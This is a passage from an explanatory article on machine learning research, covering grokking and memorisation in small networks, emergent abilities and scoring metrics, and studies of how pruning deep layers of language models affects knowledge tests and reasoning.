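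Its hidden units fell into two groups, one with high IPR and one with low. When the team deleted units in order, lowest IPR first, the network lost the wrong answers it had memorised but stayed accurate on unseen sums. Deleting the highest first had the opposite effect. So a network can grok while still keeping what it has memorised.

Strong weight decay made the network stop memorising the wrong labels. The network first reached high accuracy on the training and test sets, and then its training accuracy fell abruptly to about 65%, because it now gave the correct answers to the sums with wrong labels. Still stronger weight decay shrank the weights until the network lost everything it had learned. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also replaced memorising units with generalising ones. Batch normalisation, which rescales the units' outputs, left the memorising units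 in place but reduced their effect.

Doshi and colleagues found that weight decay had a similar effect on one-layer transformers and three-layer ReLU networks. They could identify the memorising units only because they already knew what the generalising ones look like, and nobody has such a description for language models.

### Solving tasks that were not in the training data

The group's next study, *Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024), came closer to what language models do. The researchers trained transformers on tasks of the form ax + by modulo 29, with one task for each of the 841 choices of a and b. The model had to infer the rule from up to 32 worked examples in its input, without being shown a and b. This is called in-context learning.

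A six-block model trained on few tasks could handle only those tasks. When trained on 256 or more, it could also solve new tasks, but its performance on the training tasks got worse. The team takes this as a sign that the model had stopped picking from a list of memorised rules and begun working out the rule from the examples. At exactly 256 tasks, the ability appeared during training and then faded, so the researchers had to stop training early to keep it.

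Models also needed a depth of at least two blocks to solve unseen tasks, and a two-block model relied mostly on a shortcut the team calls ratio matching. If an example shows that (1, 2) gives 5, then (3, 6) must give 15, because both inputs have tripled. This works only if the new pair is a multiple of a pair in the examples. A four-block model given about ten examples could add multiples of several examples, which covers nearly every case. The team could explain less of what individual parts of the deeper models did, and left open which lessons apply to real language models.

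### Jumps over time and jumps with size

In the abstract of his 2024 talk, Gromov treated "emergent capabilities" and "grokking" as names for one effect, but the usual experiments measure different things. A grokking curve follows one network through training, with its size and data fixed. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so each point on an emergence curve is a separate model. A jump on one curve doesn't imply a jump on the other. *Learning to grok* reports thresholds in the number of tasks and blocks, which are a closer parallel to emergent abilities than Gromov's original run is.

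The jumps in small models are also more predictable than his talk suggested. The IPR and the striped pattern give some warning, but researchers have to know what the final features will be before they can look for these signs. Mallinar and colleagues proposed a more general measure, which compares a model's current features with those it has at the end of training. It doesn't require a theory of the task, but researchers can compute it only after training is over.

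Some of the sudden improvements seen as models get larger may come from how researchers score them. Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that emergent abilities are a "mirage" produced by nonlinear or discontinuous metrics. Suppose a model must get all ten digits of an answer right, and its chance of getting each digit right is independent of the others. If that chance rises from 80% to 90% to 99%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 11% to 35% to 90%. A score that gave credit for each digit would rise much more gradually, from 80% to 99%.

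The choice of metric doesn't explain every sudden jump. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers, whatever the metric. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. In some cases, models that differ only in their random seed split into those with the ability and those without it.

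### Could a smooth curve hide many small jumps?

In his 2023 paper, Gromov suggested that grokking may also happen on real data, with each new feature adding so little that the learning curve looks continuous. In their 2026 paper on scaling laws, Barkeshli and colleagues mention a simple theory of how this could work. If a model has to learn many separate tasks whose importance follows a power law, then the total loss also follows a power law, even if the model learns each task suddenly.

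Their random-walk experiments, described earlier, show that a smooth curve needs no such explanation. They fitted the loss with

L = E + A/N^a,

where N is here the number of weights in the model, E is the loss that no model could remove, and A and a are constants. The exponent a was about 1.03, so doubling the number of weights roughly halved the removable loss. For the amount of data the exponent was about 0.75, so doubling the data cut the removable loss by about 40%. The task amounts to learning a table of probabilities, with no obvious set of separate skills to acquire one by one. Smooth scaling is therefore compatible with Gromov's suggestion but is not evidence for it.

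Better evidence would come from tracking individual skills during training. Mallinar and colleagues did this on a very small scale by training their kernel machine on two modular tasks at once, and it grokked them at different times. For large models, Gu and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Li and others of grokking during language model pretraining. Gromov called for artificial datasets whose hierarchical structure researchers can control, so that they would know in advance which features a model has to learn and could check whether it learns each one suddenly.

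## What happens when the deeper layers of a language model are removed?

Some language models can lose between a fifth and a half of their layers, mostly deep ones, and still do almost as well on multiple-choice tests of knowledge. But they get steadily worse at predicting text as layers are removed, and much worse at arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether this shows where a model stores its knowledge.

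### Choosing which layers to cut

A transformer's residual connections add each layer's output to a running total, so removing one layer changes the input to every later layer. Gromov and colleagues reasoned that removing layers should do little damage if those layers had barely changed the total. They also expected deep layers to be safer to remove than shallow ones, because fewer layers follow them.

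They measured the change with the angular distance, which is the angle between the vector entering a block of layers and the vector leaving it, divided by π:

d = (1/π) arccos(cosine similarity)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. A similarity of 0.95 gives a distance of about 0.10, and a similarity of 0 gives 0.5. The team used the vectors at the last token of each text, since only that position depends on the whole text, and averaged the distances over 10,000 passages from the web.

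The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the number of layers to remove, n.
2. Measure the angular distance across every block of n consecutive layers.
3. Delete the block with the smallest distance and pass its old input straight to the layer after it.
4. If necessary, heal the model by training it briefly on ordinary text.

With 80 layers and n = 30, step 2 compares 51 blocks. Distances were generally smallest among the deeper layers, but blocks that included the last layer had some of the largest. This suggested a simpler method that needs no measurements, which is to cut the deepest layers but keep the last one.

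### What the models lost

The team tested seven openly available models from 2023, with 2.7 to 70 billion weights. They healed the pruned models by training them on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. Each experiment fitted on a single graphics processor because they used QLoRA, a method that saves memory by storing the weights at low precision and training only small add-on matrices.

Their main test was MMLU, a set of four-option questions on many subjects, where guessing scores 25%. As they removed more layers, accuracy stayed nearly flat and then fell abruptly to the level of guessing:

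| Model | Share of layers removed when accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 (7B, 13B and 70B) | about 45–55% |
| Mistral-7B | about 35% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | about 25% |
| Qwen (7B and 14B) | about 20% |

BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about a passage, showed a similar pattern. Larger and deeper models tended to be more robust. The team suggested that small models have fewer unneeded weights because they train on more text for their size, or that deep models have more layers that can be removed. The Qwen models had unusual patches of high similarity among their shallow layers, which probably explains their early collapse.

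When the team cut the block with the smallest distance, healing raised MMLU accuracy only modestly. Healing mattered much more under the simpler rule, where Llama-2-70B's accuracy soon dropped to near guessing if the model wasn't healed. After healing, it did almost as well as when the team chose the block by distance.

Before healing, the loss on next-token prediction rose sharply at about the point where accuracy collapsed. After healing, the loss rose slowly and evenly as more layers were removed, with no jump where MMLU accuracy fell. A healed model could therefore be guessing on MMLU while still predicting ordinary text fairly well. This is consistent with the argument that a jump in one metric need not appear in another, but the team could not explain why healing smoothed the loss but not the accuracy.

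### How the interpretation changed

The first version of the paper, a preprint from March 2024, was largely about efficiency. Llama-2-70B takes up 140 gigabytes. Gromov and colleagues calculated that storing each weight in 4 bits and removing half the layers would reduce this to about 17.5 gigabytes, and that the shorter model would also need half as much computation.

The preprint also suggested that the result could mean either that current training methods fail to make proper use of the deeper layers or that the shallow layers play a critical role in storing knowledge. Both could be true. The only tasks it tested were MMLU and BoolQ, although its introduction described minimal loss of "downstream performance" in general.

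By late 2024, Gromov and colleagues were presenting the work at a workshop as a study of where knowledge is stored. The 2025 conference version limits the main claim to question answering and adds tests of reasoning. The team needed these tests because its own loss measurements had shown that deleting each layer makes the model worse at predicting text, which suggests it should also do worse on some tasks.

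They considered two explanations. The deeper layers might carry out complicated computations such as reasoning, or they might matter whenever a model has to write many tokens before it answers, because small errors build up. The team tested Llama-2-70B on GSM8K, which consists of school-level maths problems, and on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage. Scores on both fell with any amount of pruning. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, accuracy again stayed fairly flat before it collapsed. The team took this as initial evidence that the deeper layers matter for reasoning and that the length of the answers does not explain the drop in scores.

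The evidence against the build-up of errors is weak. The complete model scored about 69% on MMLU when it answered directly but only about 43% when it wrote out its reasoning. Since the reasoning evidently wasn't helping, this test provides little evidence about tasks that depend on a long chain of correct steps.

### Do models underuse their deeper layers?

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that the deeper layers contribute little because of a common design choice called Pre-LayerNorm. Each layer works on a copy of the running total, rescaled to a standard size, and then adds its output to the total. The total itself keeps growing, so the late layers' additions are small by comparison and those layers pass on their input almost unchanged.

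Their best evidence comes from comparing two models with 130 million weights that differed only in where the rescaling took place. In the Pre-LayerNorm model, removing almost any single layer after the first did little harm. In the other model, which rescaled after each layer, the early layers were expendable and the deep ones were important. As a remedy, the team proposed multiplying the rescaled input of layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ, so that the sixteenth layer's input is a quarter of its usual size. This lowered the training loss in models of up to 7 billion weights.

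The mathematical part of the argument is weaker. It assumes the weights are random and independent, and proves only that the variance of the running total grows somewhere between linearly and exponentially with depth. The conclusion that deep layers do almost nothing follows only if the growth is close to exponential. But the experiments show that a model's design affects which of its layers are expendable.

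In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied what late layers contribute by skipping single layers of Llama 3.1 70B. Skipping a layer in the second half hardly affected what later layers computed or what the model predicted for later tokens, but it affected the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an early layer did. They concluded that the second half mostly refines the probabilities of the next token. This would explain the pruning results rather well, because without that refinement the loss on text would rise, but the most probable of four answers would seldom change.

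If models used their depth to reason step by step, harder problems should depend more on late layers. Csordás and colleagues found no sign of this in maths problems of increasing difficulty or in questions that require more steps, although they used only 20 examples at each level. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, reached a similar conclusion for Qwen-2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion weights, including versions trained to reason at length. But their three measures gave different estimates of how much depth a model uses. For the 32-billion model on GSM8K, the switch from computing to refining came 73%, 91% or 94% of the way through, depending on the measure. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are somewhat unstable.

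Angular distance has its own problem, because vectors in a running total grow more alike with depth whatever the layers do. Suppose every layer adds a correction of the same size, at right angles to all the earlier ones, so that no layer duplicates another. The totals after 10 and 20 layers then have a cosine similarity of √(10/20), which gives an angular distance of 0.25. The totals after 70 and 80 layers have a similarity of √(70/80) and a distance of only about 0.12, so the deeper block looks less active although it adds just as much.

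Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) worked out a related effect in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*. They summarised the similarity between all pairs of layers in one number, which is 1 if every layer holds the same information and equals the number of layers if they are all unrelated. Even if the layers' corrections are at right angles to each other, this number stays below 2 in a model of any depth. It was lower still in 15 of the 16 language models they measured, mainly because their layers' corrections partly overlapped. Gahtan and colleagues warn that a low value does not prove that layers go unused.

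So a small angular distance helps to identify layers that can be removed, but it doesn't measure how much they contribute. Deeper models also tend to perform better. Csordás's team found this across 132 base models, even after allowing for other effects of scale. The late layers in current models do contribute, though probably less than they could.

### Is knowledge shallow and reasoning deep?

Part of the robustness on MMLU may come from the way researchers score it. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. When they compared the probabilities the model gave the listed answers, only the first few layers mattered much. When the model had to write its answer, removing a middle or deep layer also lowered the score substantially. Both methods used the same questions,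 so the knowledge required can't explain the difference.

HellaSwag is also weak evidence for a link between deep layers and reasoning. Song and colleagues found that removing any single middle or late layer from Llama-3.1-8B had a negligible effect on its HellaSwag score, whereas in the earlier study any pruning made Llama-2-70B worse at the test. The two studies used different models and removed different numbers of layers, so they don't strictly contradict each other.

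The results for mathematics are more consistent, but the deepest layers aren't the only ones that matter. Song's team found that layers 6, 23 and 35 of Qwen3-8B were especially important for GSM8K, and layer 6 is near the start of the model. Removing a layer could lower accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested whether more training could repair such damage. They removed a quarter of the layers from several models, then trained the shortened models on answers written by the originals. Llama-3.1-8B recovered about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on tasks where it had to write the solution. Even when the team retrained all the weights on GSM8K's training problems, Llama scored 51.5% on the test, down from 79.3% before pruning, and Mistral scored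 11.3%, down from 46.1%.

To look for the cause, the same team asked questions such as "What is (7 + 5) − 6?" and scored only the first token of the answer. Removing a single layer near the middle of Llama substantially reduced accuracy. In Qwen, removing layer 23 led to many unbalanced brackets in code. For most layers, removing just that one did little damage to summaries. A summary takes many tokens and the sum takes only one, so answer length can't be the whole explanation. Pruning damages particular computations, and their location varies from model to model.

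Length still seems to matter for models that reason in thousands of tokens, which the 2024 experiments did not include. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) pruned Qwen3-8B with ShortGPT, a method that removes the layers that change their input least. MMLU accuracy declined gradually, but removing one layer sharply reduced accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, and removing a tenth of the layers brought it near zero. Pruned models often expressed doubt about a correct step again and again, or repeated one statement endlessly. Training on 10,000 worked solutions helped but did not restore the original performance.

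Wang and colleagues' results thus give some support to the explanation that Gromov's team had set aside, that errors build up over a long answer. But hard problems also require more computation, and results on AIME24 don't separate the effect of length from the effect of difficulty. Summaries are also long, but a poor sentence in one rarely ruins the rest the way a wrong step can ruin a proof.

Some researchers now treat the division between knowledge in shallow layers and reasoning in deep layers as a hypothesis to test. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite the pruning paper as part of the evidence for a partial division, but say that such findings do not imply a strict separation. Most tasks need both knowledge and reasoning.

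### Does surviving a deletion show where knowledge is?

Even if a model still answers a question after losing a layer, that layer may have held a second copy of the relevant knowledge. A model can also fail when the knowledge is still in its weights but the remaining layers can no longer use it. The abrupt collapse on MMLU could therefore mean that the last cut removed essential knowledge, as the authors suggest, or that it left the model unable to use knowledge it still had.

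Healing also makes the results harder to interpret, because the training could in principle restore knowledge that the deletion removed. Gromov and colleagues argue that healing only repairs the mismatch between the layers on either side of the gap. They point out that the simple rule and the similarity method give nearly the same results after healing, but very different results before it.

That comparison alone doesn't prove their point, since training could have taught both models the same things, but two other facts make their view plausible. A few hundred million tokens of general web text are unlikely to teach a model the contents of exams in many subjects. And with the similarity method, much of the robustness on MMLU was present before any healing. So the remaining layers probably hold enough knowledge to pass the test. These layers are shallow only in a loose sense, since they include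 roughly the first 40 layers of Llama-2-70B.

Extensive retraining would make the inference much less secure, but it does not always restore lost abilities. Shrestha's team examined Minitron, a version of Llama 3.1 with half the layers that was trained on about 94 billion more tokens, nearly 300 times as many as in the longest healing run. After some additional fine-tuning, it still scored only about half as high as the original model on GSM8K. Minitron's developers chose its layers and training data differently, so the comparison is indirect and the result is only suggestive.

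### Gromov's later work on depth

Gromov has since worked on models that can select which layers to use. Cowsik, He and Gromov say in *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) that the pruning result originally motivated their work. They say it showed that deeper layers contribute little to simple benchmarks but have large effects on more complex ones.

Their models consist of modules, such as attention blocks and MLPs, that have no fixed order. At each step, a small classifier called a router sends each token to one or two modules, and the model learns the routes during training. Some modules do nothing, so a token can skip a step, and the researchers can adjust the routers to encourage skipping. The models did about as well as ordinary ones on images and text, and learned to use less computation with little drop in performance.

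Some of the paths were easy to interpret. For example, forms of the verb "to be" tended to follow the same path. A few paths were very common and most were rare, roughly following a power law. This alone isn't evidence of learning, because models with random weights showed a similar pattern. Cowsik and colleagues say their models are too small to support any claims about reasoning, so it remains unknown whether routing would make better use of depth on the tasks that pruning harms most.

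Gromov also helped to design language models for phones. In *MobileLLM-Flash*, Huang, Fedorov and colleagues (2026) shortened and narrowed an existing model in 200 ways, ranking its layers with a similarity measure that they credit to the pruning paper. They trained each candidate on 2.6 billion tokens and estimated how fast it would run on a phone. They then trained the best three on 500 billion tokens, over 1,500 times as many as in the longest healing run in 2024. With that much retraining, pruning is mainly a low-compute way to start a new model, and its success is weak evidence of what the missing layers did.

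Huang and colleagues found that among models with the same number of weights, deeper ones generally had a lower loss but ran more slowly, so a shallow, wide model is the better choice when a phone has to respond quickly. They also let some layers skip attention. On one question-answering test, a model that skipped it in more than three layers in a row scored 8.8%, while an equally fast model that spread the skips out scored 33.2%.
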